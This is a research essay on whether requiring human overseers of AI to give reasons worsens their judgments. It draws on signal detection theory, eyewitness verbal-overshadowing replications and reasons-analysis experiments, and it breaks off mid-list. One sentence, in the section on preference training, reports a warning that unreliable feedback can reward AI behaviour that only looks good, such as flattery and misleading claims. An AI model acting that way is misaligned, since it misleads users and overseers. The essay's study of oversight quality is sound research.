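# Does asking human overseers to justify their judgments make those judgments worse?

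## What overseers are asked to explain, and how a worse judgment is measured

AI developers rely on people, called overseers, to judge what their systems produce. An overseer might compare two answers, check a claim, or decide whether a finished piece of work is good enough. The developer uses these judgments to train the system, choose between versions of it, or catch its mistakes. Developers often require overseers to give reasons for their judgments. This rule is called a justification requirement, and the reasons are called the rationale. Psychologists have long studied what happens when people must explain their judgments, mostly in settings unrelated to AI, and have found that giving reasons impairs some judgments and improves others.

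*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a typical case. Sixteen annotators, all with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of long research reports that AI systems had written in response to the same query. Annotators first noted in scratch space what the query called for, then read both reports in full, then reread them side by side before picking one. The interface did not allow ties, and it required annotators to write one to three sentences in a box labelled "Dominant Reason" explaining what had decided their choice, for instance that one report covered more of the sub-questions and the other contradicted itself about dates. Each pair was meant to take 10 to 15 minutes. The developers used the reasons for quality control, not for training, with a lead annotator auditing a random 2% of the finished items and every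 item marked as low-confidence.

Nobody can tell from this project whether the box changed which report the annotators picked, because every annotator filled it in for every pair. Finding out would require a comparison group without the box and some way of deciding which picks were right.

### Where human judgments enter AI training and checking

Preference training is the most familiar use. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons that the chipmaker Nvidia collected for this purpose. Three to five people rated each pair of AI answers on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Judgments like these train a reward model, which is an AI model that predicts which answer people will prefer. In the usual formulation, the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the predicted probability that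 a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal numbers give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developer then trains the main system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model can score far more answers than people could read, a consistent error in the original judgments affects many answers beyond those people compared. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good, such as misleading claims and flattery.

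Developers also use expert review to measure what a system can do. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at OpenAI, professionals compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation, some by AI models and some by human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the graders wrote detailed justifications.

Both uses assume that the overseer can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that work when the overseer can't do this unaided, because the system knows more or the task is too long to check. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this as reducing a hard problem to easier ones that people can judge reliably. An AI assistant might point out flaws to the overseer, or the overseer might judge a debate between two AI systems arguing for opposing answers.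 In both cases a person still makes the final decision, and a developer can ask them to explain it.

### How justification requirements differ

Overseers can be asked for reasons before or after they make a judgment. The annotators of the research reports wrote their reasons afterwards, but the order of the boxes on the page doesn't reliably show when they started thinking about those reasons. An annotator could judge up to 30 pairs a day, and from the second pair onwards knew while reading that they would have to give a reason.

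The rationale can be free-text, written in the overseer's own words, or extractive, copied or marked from the material. Benk and Miller (2026) used extractive rationales in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Participants decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme and, if it did, picked out the words that supported it. Free-text rationales may have to follow rules. Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published, annotators justify each answer's helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words and their preference in another 10 to 50. The helpfulness rationale must open with a set phrase and may not contain first-person statements, lists or anything vague, so an overseer whose real reason is a vague sense that something is wrong isn't allowed to give it.

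Justifications also differ in who reads them. Scratch notes stay with the writer, while an audited rationale goes to someone who may send the item back. Finally, a developer can ask for reasons on every item or only on a sample, and may not read every reason it asks for. The research-report project required a reason for every pair but guaranteed an audit for only a few. An annotator who does not know which few may well write every reason with a reader in mind.

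These choices can be combined in any way, so "asking for reasons" covers quite different tasks. For example, a private note made before a decision has little in common with a public defence written after one.

### Whether the judgment changes, and whether the reason is true

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) distinguished two ways a spoken or written account of one's thinking can go wrong. The account is reactive if producing it changes the thinking, either by altering the process, and perhaps its outcome, or only by slowing it down. It is nonveridical if it does not accurately describe the thinking. For overseers, whether having to justify a judgment changes it is therefore a separate question from whether the rationale accurately describes how the overseer reached it, and each question needs its own evidence.

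An overseer's rationale can be true or false whether or not being asked for it made the judgment worse. Suppose an overseer would normally pick the better-argued report but, when told to give a reason, starts counting citations, picks the report with more of them, and writes "more citations". The rationale accurately describes how they chose, but the judgment is worse. Another overseer might pick the report they would have picked anyway and then make up a respectable reason, which makes the rationale false but leaves the judgment unchanged.

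Which failure matters more depends on how the developer uses the text. In the research-report project, only the choice went into training, so a made-up reason would do little damage beyond misleading the auditor. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped their experts' justifications to find out why the models lost. They reported, for example, that three of the four models they analysed lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. Such a finding is reliable only to the extent that the experts wrote down their real reasons.

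### Accuracy, discrimination, response bias and calibration

The obvious measure of whether judgments got worse is accuracy, the share that are correct. But as Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy*, accuracy mixes how well a judge tells good work from bad with how much doubt the judge needs before rejecting something. The first is discrimination, and the second is response bias, a general leaning towards one answer, such as approving or rejecting.

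Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew up around tasks like spotting faint signals, separates the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard methods, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study people who oversee AI. The calculation needs only two proportions. If the overseer's job is to reject flawed answers, the hit rate is the share of flawed answers rejected and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers rejected. Then

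d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The quantity d′ measures discrimination, the distance between flawed and sound answers as the overseer perceives them, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means guessing. The criterion c measures response bias, and a higher c means that the overseer wants more evidence of a flaw before rejecting.

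An invented example shows why the split is useful. Overseers A and B each judge 100 sound and 100 flawed answers. When they don't have to justify their judgments, each rejects 70 of the flawed answers and 20 of the sound ones. Each therefore makes 150 correct judgments out of 200 and has a d′ of 0.524 − (−0.842), or about 1.37. Both are then required to give reasons for their judgments.

| | Flawed answers rejected | Sound answers rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
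|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, no reasons | 70 | 20 | 75% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| A, with reasons | 50 | 9 | 70.5% | 1.34 | 0.67 |
| B, with reasons | 60 | 30 | 65% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Both overseers are less accurate than before, but for different reasons. A can still tell flawed answers from sound ones about as well as before but now demands stronger evidence before rejecting an answer, perhaps because A must be able to put the reason into words. B has lost much of the ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones. A developer could correct A by telling A to reject answers more readily, but no such instruction would help B.

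It is not even clear that A has got worse. Suppose that only 100 answers in 1,000 are flawed and that both rates stay the same. Without reasons, A gets 79% right. With reasons, A gets 86.9% right, because sound answers are now so common that avoiding false alarms counts for more. B falls from 79% to 69%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule for where the threshold should sit:

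β* = [P(sound) / P(flawed)] × [(value of passing a sound answer + cost of rejecting one) / (value of catching a flaw + cost of missing one)]

Here β* is how many times more likely the evidence must be under a flawed answer than under a sound one for rejection to be the better choice. With nine sound answers for every flawed one and equal stakes, β* is 9. If catching a flaw matters nine times as much, β* drops back to 1 and A's new caution is a mistake. This is a practical concern for people who audit AI systems for rare misbehaviour because, as AISI notes, nearly everything they see may be fine.

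Experiments show that response bias and discrimination can change separately. Benk and Miller gave 290 people the word-theme task with different kinds of AI help. People who received a recommendation from the AI needed less evidence to accept a theme than people without help (c was lower by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the design), but neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. Task knowledge was associated with better discrimination but did not protect against the shift. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), by contrast, training in how to spot AI-generated images raised d′ by 0.36 without significantly changing the criterion. Neither experiment tested a justification requirement.

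Each d′ in the table rests on 200 answers and has a standard error of roughly 0.19, so even B's large drop is only a little over two standard errors, and a smaller loss in one overseer would be indistinguishable from noise. At extreme hit or false-alarm rates, the measures also fail to separate worse discrimination from greater suspicion. Chen and colleagues had AI models check recommendations that came with more or less detailed accounts of how another model had reached them. The checkers caught nearly every planted error at every level of detail, but the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible checker wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. When the hit rate is already at its ceiling, extra false alarms also lower the calculated d′, even if the judge has only become more suspicious.

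When overseers compare two answers, they choose between them instead of accepting or rejecting one, so response bias means favouring the first or second position. Developers can largely cancel this bias by randomising the order, as the research-report project did. Randomising doesn't remove a preference for longer answers, which comes from attending to the wrong thing and shows up as poorer discrimination.

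An overseer is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the judgments they hold with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose A and B attach 80% confidence to every rejection. When they give no reasons, 70 of their 90 rejections are correct, or 78%, which is close to their stated confidence. When they give reasons, A is right in 50 of 59 rejections, or 85%, while B is right in only 60 of 90, or 67%, and so is overconfident with no way of noticing.

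Good calibration helps a developer decide whom to believe on each item. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker whose confidence was fairly well calibrated. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote on those sentences raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%.

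### What counts as correct

All of these measures require someone to know which answers were flawed. The clearest standard is an answer fixed in advance, as in a puzzle, an exam question or a recommendation with a planted error. But tasks with such answers are less realistic. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose creativity and pace nobody can check against a key. Developers most need human judgment for this sort of work.

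When there is no answer key, researchers turn to experts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) took up sandwiching, a then-untested experimental design that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. It uses an AI model that is more capable than the participants but less capable than a group of experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge how well they did only at the end. For their first test, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided, but each task had only four participants. Jain and colleagues likewise scored ordinary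 raters against "golden" labels from high-quality human raters. Individual raters matched those labels 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several raters did so 80.6% of the time.

A third standard is the later outcome, such as whether the code runs or the advice turns out well. AISI's agenda assumes that an output has some true quality even when only its consequences would reveal it. Outcomes are hard to dispute, but they arrive late, and people want to catch the most dangerous mistakes before the consequences appear.

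Many projects have none of these and fall back on whether experts agree with one another, which is a much weaker standard. In the research-report project, two annotators picked the same report 71.4% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time, so the annotators were about 43% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues found 71% agreement among their professionals. Agreement between annotators does not set an upper bound for models trained on their labels, although the research-report paper treats its 71.4% as a practical one. If each annotator were independently right 83% of the time, two of them would agree about 71% of the time, but the majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. A model could in principle match those majority labels far more often than the annotators match each other.

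High agreement can make judgments look better than they are. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgments on each item and dropping the items on which even those diverged widely. Agreement also doesn't show that the judges were attending to the right thing. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that someone who judges code without understanding its syntax may have to go by style. Two such judges could agree every time and both be wrong. If a justification requirement pushed every overseer towards the same easily stated feature, it would raise agreement in the same way, and a developer who tracked only agreement would record an improvement.

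## Describing something can make it harder to recognise

Some of the clearest evidence that describing something can impair a later judgment comes from eyewitness research. Participants watch a crime on video and then try to pick the culprit out of a line-up, so the researchers know which answer is right. In many of these experiments, people who described the culprit before seeing the line-up did worse than people who did not. Psychologists call this impairment verbal overshadowing.

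### The robbery experiment and its replication

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed participants a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. In the first experiment, everyone spent the next 20 minutes on an unrelated task. Half then wrote a description of the robber, while the other half listed US states and their capitals. Finally, everyone looked at photographs of eight people and either picked out the robber or said that he wasn't there. The share who picked the robber was 64% among those who had listed capitals and 39% among those who had described him, a difference of 25 percentage points. In another of the paper's experiments, participants wrote the description straight after the video and did a ten-minute task before the line-up. The difference was 22 points, but the sample was so small that the true figure could have been anywhere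 from under 1 point to 44.

Later studies found effects of different sizes, and some found none. *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) pooled 29 comparisons with 2,018 participants and found a small average effect (Fisher's Zr = −0.12), equivalent to about 12 percentage points. The effect was stronger when the line-up came immediately after the description and when the instructions pushed people to describe the face in detail. The average may have been too high, because the published studies reported more significant results than their sample sizes should have produced.

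Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, which used the original video and photographs and registered their plans in advance. The protocol required at least 50 people in each condition at each laboratory, or at least 3,100 in all. By mistake, it had participants write the description straight after the video and then do the 20-minute filler task, a crossword, which reversed the order used in the 1990 paper's first experiment. One laboratory noticed, and the organisers decided to run a second round in the original order before anyone had analysed the results of the first. Twenty-two of the laboratories took part, each with at least 30 people per condition, or at least 1,320 in all.

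When the description came straight after the video, people who described the robber were 4.0 percentage points less likely to pick him from the line-up than people who did not (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). No single laboratory in this first round could distinguish its own result from zero, which helps explain why earlier, smaller studies had disagreed. When the description came 20 minutes later, just before the line-up, the drop was 16.3 percentage points (12.1 to 20.5), and all 22 laboratories found one.

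### Why timing mattered

Reversing the order changed two things. In the second round, participants waited longer between seeing the robber and describing him, and they had no break between describing him and seeing the line-up. Alogna and colleagues could not tell which change made the difference.

The effect of describing may wear off. This fits Meissner and Brigham's finding that the effect was stronger when the line-up came immediately after the description. It also fits a later replication by Marmurek, Rusyn and colleagues (2022), which found that when the test immediately follows the description, the effect doesn't depend on how long after the video people give it.

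The other possibility is that people write worse descriptions once their memory has faded. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes (2018), in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, found that descriptions written after 20 minutes contained fewer words for the robber's distinctive features, such as his chin or cheeks, than earlier ones did. They then asked 128 people who had not seen the video to use the descriptions to find the robber among eight faces. Readers of early descriptions succeeded 14% of the time and readers of late ones 3% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 13% of the time, so even the early descriptions were of little use, and the late ones may have led readers to the wrong man. This evidence is weak, however, because the percentages represent only about nine and two successful readers.

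### Worse recognition or more caution

Every line-up in the 1990 experiments and in the replication contained the robber, so the researchers could measure how often people picked him, but not how often they would have picked an innocent man in his absence. The drop in correct identifications could therefore mean that describers were worse at telling the robber from other men, or that they were less willing to pick anyone. The errors in the replication hint at the second explanation. When describers made a mistake, they were more likely than non-describers to have said that the robber was absent, and less likely to have picked the wrong man.

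Wilson and colleagues separated the two by leaving the robber out for about half of their participants. They ran two experiments with six-person line-ups and two with "showups", in which the witness sees a single photograph and says whether it shows the culprit. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* (Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues, 2022) did the same with 2,000 people and a new video of a man stealing a handbag from a parked car. The table shows the share of people who picked the culprit when he was there, and the share who picked a given innocent person when he was not.

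| Experiment | Description written | Culprit picked: without → with description | Innocent person picked: without → with description | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, line-up | Straight after video | 49% → 52% | 11% → 9% | No significant change |
| Wilson and colleagues, showup | Straight after video | 65% → 57% | 29% → 18% | No significant change |
| Wilson and colleagues, line-up | 20 minutes later | 62% → 38% | 9% → 7% | Worse |
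| Wilson and colleagues, showup | 20 minutes later | 68% → 43% | 25% → 17% | Worse |
| Holdstock and colleagues, ages 18–30 | 20 minutes later | 60% → 44% | 6% → 3% | No significant change |
| Holdstock and colleagues, ages 60 and over | 20 minutes later | 37% → 20% | 6% → 4% | No significant change |

Describers picked fewer innocent people in all six comparisons. If describing had only made witnesses worse at telling faces apart, they would have picked more innocent people, so it must also have made them more cautious. For the showups, we can measure discrimination (d′) and caution (c) using the formulas in the previous section. When people wrote the description straight away, c rose from 0.08 to 0.37, while d′ went from 0.94 to 1.09, a change too small to distinguish from chance. When they wrote it 20 minutes later, c rose from 0.10 to 0.57 and d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.78.

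It is less certain that late descriptions generally reduce discrimination, because studies have found this less consistently than the extra caution. Smith and Flowe (2015), in *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect*, also found poorer discrimination after an ordinary free description. Holdstock and colleagues found no significant loss, even with the same timing as the experiments in which Wilson and colleagues found one. But Holdstock and colleagues' estimates of discrimination were lower for describers in both age groups, so they may have missed a small loss.

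In Wilson and colleagues' late-description experiments, describing reduced the number of correct identifications, but confident identifications remained good evidence. High-confidence picks from a line-up were right 91% of the time with a description and 95% without, and high-confidence identifications from showups were right 87% of the time either way.

### Three explanations

Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, sort the proposed causes into content, processing and criterion explanations.

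According to the content explanation, what the witness writes in the description impairs recognition. A witness remembers a face in more detail than words can capture, so they leave out what they can't put into words and fill the gaps with generic or mistaken details. At the line-up, they compare the photographs partly with this description instead of with the remembered face. If this is right, poorer descriptions should do more harm, and describing one thing should not affect memory for another.

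The evidence that poor descriptions cause the harm is mixed. In one experiment that Chin and Schooler review, the effect was strongest among people who had to fill 25 lines with description even if they felt they were guessing. But several studies found no link between the quality of a description and later recognition. Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013), in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, found no such link in children or adults, although describing a face impaired recognition in both. The harm also spreads to faces that people never described. People who saw a man's face and a woman's face and described one of them became worse at recognising both. In other experiments, people who saw 13 faces and described only the last became worse at recognising the first 12.

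The description doesn't seem to erase the original memory either. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino (1997) point to an experiment in the 1990 paper in which giving people less time to choose reduced the impairment. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler had expected this because they assumed that people recall the accurate visual memory before the distorted verbal one. If so, the two memories compete, and the right conditions could bring the visual one back.

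According to the processing explanation, describing a face changes how people look at the photographs. People normally recognise a face as a whole, but they describe its separate parts, such as the nose, the hair and the shape of the jaw. They may keep looking at parts when the line-up appears, which is a poor way to recognise a face. If so, the harm should spread to faces they did not describe, as it does, and fade as they return to their usual way of looking. In one study, listening to music or working on a maze between the description and the test removed the effect. The same harm should also be possible without any description. Macrae and Lewis produced it in 2001 by showing people large letters made up of small ones. People who had to report the small letters were later worse at identifying the robber than a control group, and people who had to report the large letters were better.

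This accounts for more of the findings, but Chin and Schooler note that hardly anyone had measured the supposed shift directly, for instance by checking whether describers pay more attention to the small letters. It also fails to explain experiments in which naming a picture while first looking at it makes it harder to manipulate mentally later. People in those experiments processed the picture verbally from the start, so there should be no mismatch between how they learned it and how they used it.

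The criterion explanation, which Clare and Lewandowsky proposed in 2004, is that describing a face makes people realise how little they remember, so they become less willing to pick anyone. If so, describing the face should help when the culprit is absent from the line-up, hurt when he is present, and make no difference when people have to pick someone. Clare and Lewandowsky found all three results. The rise in caution in the later experiments also fits this explanation. But other researchers have found impairment even when participants had to choose, and caution alone cannot explain the poorer discrimination in Wilson and colleagues' late-description experiments.

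Chin and Schooler expect different causes to operate in different situations. The later results support at least two causes, since people can become more cautious with or without becoming worse at telling faces apart.

### Colours, voices and wine

Researchers have found similar impairments in memory for colours, voices, music, abstract figures and mushrooms, all of which people can recognise much better than they can describe. But when Schooler and Engstler-Schooler tested memory for spoken statements, which are already in words, rehearsing them verbally improved recognition slightly.

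Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, tested whether this effect depends on the gap between how well people can perceive something and how well they can describe it. Their 107 participants included 39 novices who drank red wine less than once a month, 43 regular drinkers with little or no training, and 25 experts, who were wine professionals or had taken several wine seminars. Everyone tasted a red wine from an opaque cup, then spent four minutes either describing it or doing a crossword. They then tasted four wines, including the original, and rated each from 1 (certain it was a different wine) to 7 (certain it was the same). Their score was their rating for the original wine minus their average rating for the other three.

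Describing the wine significantly lowered scores only among the untrained regular drinkers. The experts' scores hardly changed, and the novices' scores rose, though not quite significantly. When they did the crossword, the regular drinkers could tell wines apart about as well as the experts. But on a quiz about wine terms and knowledge, they averaged only 1.9 out of 4, compared with 3.8 for the experts and 1.1 for the novices. The best predictor of a person's score was how often they drank red wine if they had done the crossword, and their quiz result if they had described the wine. Describing the wine seems to have made people rely on what they could say about it, which was a problem only for those who were better at tasting wine than describing it.

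Greater caution does not obviously explain this result. Someone who became less willing to call any wine the same would lower all four ratings, which would leave the score unchanged. But people who simply lost confidence might have kept their ratings closer to 4, the mark for guessing, which would have lowered their scores, so the test does not rule out caution entirely.

Melcher and Schooler did not assign people to levels of expertise, and drinkers who take courses may differ in other ways from those who don't. In 2004 they addressed this by training people to recognise mushrooms. Describing the mushrooms made recognition worse for people who had practised telling them apart by eye, but better for people who had learned concepts for classifying them.

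In the wine study, the impairment also disappeared when participants repeated the task with new wines. The regular drinkers who wrote descriptions improved by 2.8 points, and describing no longer had a significant effect at any level of expertise. Studies of faces and music have found the same pattern.

### What carries over to judging AI output

An overseer can usually still see the AI's output while deciding, and most of that output is text. The witnesses and wine tasters had to remember something that was hard to put into words. They also gave descriptions before choosing, whereas an overseer gives reasons, often after deciding. None of these experiments asked people to describe a text and then judge it while they could still read it.

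The content explanation mostly doesn't apply to overseers. An overseer who has summarised an answer badly can look at it again, and the answer is already in words, like the spoken statements that people remembered slightly better after rehearsing them. *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia* (Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter, 2024) found no effect in 61 people who lack mental imagery, but did find one in 70 others. This would make sense if describing something interferes with a remembered image, but a group of 61 could easily fail to show a modest effect.

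The risk is greater when the overseer has to rely on memory. Someone comparing two long recordings of an AI voice can't hear both at once, and by the time they choose, they may be comparing their notes on the first with the sound of the second. The same could happen with video or a very long document if the overseer doesn't go back to it. The annotators who compared AI research reports had some protection against this, because their instructions were to reread both reports side by side before choosing.

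The processing explanation could apply even when people can still see what they are judging, because it concerns what they attend to. *Let's talk about faces* (Tyler, Towler and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to testing this. In the study, 102 students worked in pairs. Each student saw one photograph, and the pair had to work out by talking whether they were looking at the same person. Before and after 20 rounds, each student individually judged pairs of photographs that stayed side by side on the screen. Accuracy on these individual judgments fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the study had no comparison group that skipped the talking, so the students may just have been tired.

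A similar shift in how overseers read text could matter most when quality depends on the whole, such as the tone of a reply or whether a long argument holds together. An overseer who has just itemised one answer's faults might read the next answer as a list of parts and miss that it contradicts itself. But the wine tasters overcame their difficulty after one round, and an overseer may judge dozens of items a day. If practice helps overseers in the same way, experiments that test each person only once will overstate the problem. Reading an argument part by part may also help when the fault lies in a single step. Experiments on reasons analysis, in which people list their reasons before stating a preference, are closer to what overseers do.

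Greater caution could also carry over to overseers, though for a slightly different reason. An overseer with the answer on the screen doesn't have to rely on a faded memory, but may still become less sure after struggling to explain a judgment. The effect of this caution would depend on the choices available. A witness can always play safe by saying that the culprit isn't there. An overseer deciding whether to reject an answer might let it through because they can't name a fault, or might reject it because they don't want to vouch for it. When an overseer has to pick one of two answers, neither choice is the safe one, so caution alone should have little effect on which answer wins. On a scale from "much better" to "much worse", caution could lead to milder ratings.

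## Giving reasons shifts weight to what is easy to say

Witnesses and wine tasters had to describe something, but developers usually ask overseers to explain why they prefer one answer or gave it a certain score. Psychologists have studied this kind of request in experiments on reasons analysis, where people list their reasons before giving their judgment. Much of this research comes from the social psychologist Timothy Wilson (not the Wilson of the line-up experiments), who did some of it with Jonathan Schooler, a co-author of the robbery study.

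### How reasons can change a judgment

*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of people who like a Monet painting. When they think about why, they may find it hard to say where the feeling came from, but easy to say that some of the colours aren't very pleasing and that a haystack is a boring subject. Both reasons count against the painting, so people may start to like it less.

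We can picture this by treating a judgment as a weighted sum:

judgment = w₁ × (feature 1) + w₂ × (feature 2) + …

Each weight w is how much a feature counts, and people can apply these weights without knowing what they are. When someone asks them for reasons, they look for features that come to mind easily, sound like plausible causes and are easy to put into words. *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999) suggests that writing a feature down also rehearses it, which makes it more active in memory when the person decides. The features people mention gain weight relative to the rest, which shifts the judgment.

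Shifting weight to what is easy to say makes a judgment worse only if the features that matter are hard to put into words and the easily stated ones favour a different answer. Wilson and colleagues doubt that giving reasons would distort anyone's opinion of a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and they are probably the real ones. Even a false reason does no harm if it supports the right judgment. For example, someone who likes a painting and wrongly credits its colours will still like it.

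Shifting the weights makes a judgment worse only if the original weights were good. Wilson and colleagues assume that people usually form preferences that suit them, but they make an exception for reactions such as racial prejudice, which people would do well to examine.

### Jams and college courses

The best-known experiment on reasons analysis, reported in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), compared 49 college students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who made a teaching video about the experiment, describe the procedure. The experts had ranked the five jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th. After tasting them, one group of students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other wrote about why they had chosen their major. The experimenter threw these sheets away. A second experimenter, who didn't know which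 group each student was in, then had the student rate the jams anonymously from 1 to 9.

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks report the results in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The correlation with the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.55 among students who had written about their major and 0.11 among those who had given reasons for their opinions of the jams.

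In their second experiment, Wilson and Schooler had 243 students choose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. According to Wilson and Schooler, analysing reasons can lead people to use poor criteria, whereas rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. Rating attributes resembles filling in a rubric, a fixed list of criteria that a judge scores one by one, so replacing free-text reasons with a rubric may not remove the problem.

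Expert opinion is a questionable standard for taste. A student who prefers the 32nd-ranked jam to the top-ranked one hasn't made a mistake, and Wilson and colleagues concede that there is no harm in disagreeing with experts if people are happy with what they choose. For the courses, "expert opinion" meant evaluations by other students, whose priorities may have been different. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that giving reasons changed people's preferences than that it made them worse. Still, students who hadn't analysed the jams agreed with the experts fairly well, which suggests that the jams differed in ways that untrained people could taste.

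Newell and Shanks also question the explanation. The ratings closely matched the opinions in the written reasons, but students may have made them match because they expected someone to check. Throwing the sheets away should have reduced this pressure, although people may also want to seem consistent to themselves. A second problem is that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have mixed up or forgotten the tastes. Five students in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam, and their ratings matched the experts' better. Five people are too few to settle this, but if the delay was the cause, the jam result is more like the line-up results than it seems.

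Thirty-one laboratories replicated the robbery experiment, but the jam experiment appears to have no direct replication on that scale. Its support comes mainly from experiments that test the same idea on other judgments, some of which have a more objective standard than taste. *Reflections on Conscious Reflection* (Halberstadt and Wilson, 2008) cites work on predicting basketball games, where the final score shows who was right, and a one-page report from 2004, *Explicit reasoning impairs judgments of Olympic dives*.

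### Posters and later satisfaction

Wilson and colleagues avoided relying on expert taste by asking people weeks later whether they were happy with their choice. They showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". One group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The experimenter told them they wouldn't have to hand in their answers, and later dropped the sheets in a bin. The other group wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters from 1 to 9 and, while the experimenter was out of the room, picked one to take home.

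Students in the control group, who hadn't analysed their reasons, rated the art posters about 7 on average and the humorous ones just under 4. Students who had analysed their reasons in writing rated them about 6 and 5.5. In the control group, 20 of the 21 students (95%) took home an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had written reasons.

An average of 25 days later, another experimenter phoned the students to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much they would sell it for. Students who had written reasons were less satisfied than the control group, by about half a standard deviation on the average question, even though they had initially rated their chosen poster slightly higher than the control group rated theirs.

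Wilson and colleagues think giving reasons changed how the students weighed the posters' features only temporarily, and that at home the students stopped analysing the poster and went back to judging it in their usual way. The written reasons fit this account. Students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster), but nearly as many reasons for disliking the art posters as for liking them (1.20 against 1.59). The control group strongly preferred the art posters, so these reasons probably don't reflect what makes people like a poster when nobody asks them to explain.

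Other details fit this explanation less well. The 14 students who wrote reasons but still took an art poster were less satisfied than art-poster owners in the control group, although under this explanation they had nothing to regret. Wilson and colleagues also expected giving reasons to do more harm to people who knew little about art. Satisfaction fell more among students who had taken few art courses (from 0.21 to −0.54, in standard deviations) than among those who had taken more (from 0.14 to −0.02). But art backgrounds were recorded for only 35 students, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

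People who use an AI system don't normally list their reasons for liking each answer, just as the students didn't analyse the poster every time they walked past it. So if a developer wants a reward model to predict what users will like, ratings from overseers who had to give reasons could be a worse guide than ratings from overseers who didn't. This could happen even on matters of taste, where no expert can say that either set of ratings is wrong.

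Ratings can closely match the reasons given for them even when giving reasons has changed the ratings. This would happen if people adopt whatever opinion their reasons imply, including people who would have judged differently without writing anything. In the poster experiment, the correlation between the opinion in a student's reasons and her later ratings averaged 0.93.

### Judging whether two stories are analogous

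Sieck and colleagues tested the same idea on text, which makes their experiments more relevant to overseers. Their standard was also more objective than taste, because they knew which pairs of stories were analogous.

In one of the stories, a hawk called Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. He shoots at her and misses. Karla realises that he wants her feathers and gives him some, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Participants compared each such story with one of four others:

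- **A literal match** has similar characters and the same plot. An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman who has shot at her and missed, and he promises not to attack eagles again.
- **A true analogy** has different characters but the same plot. A country attacks its neighbour with badly aimed missiles, the neighbour offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace.
- **A surface match** has similar characters but a different plot. An eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise not to attack, and he later kills her with a bolt that carries her own feathers.
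- **An action-only match** has different characters and a different plot, but still shares single actions such as an attack. One country sells its neighbour computers in return for a promise of peace, and the neighbour later attacks it with missiles that those computers guide.

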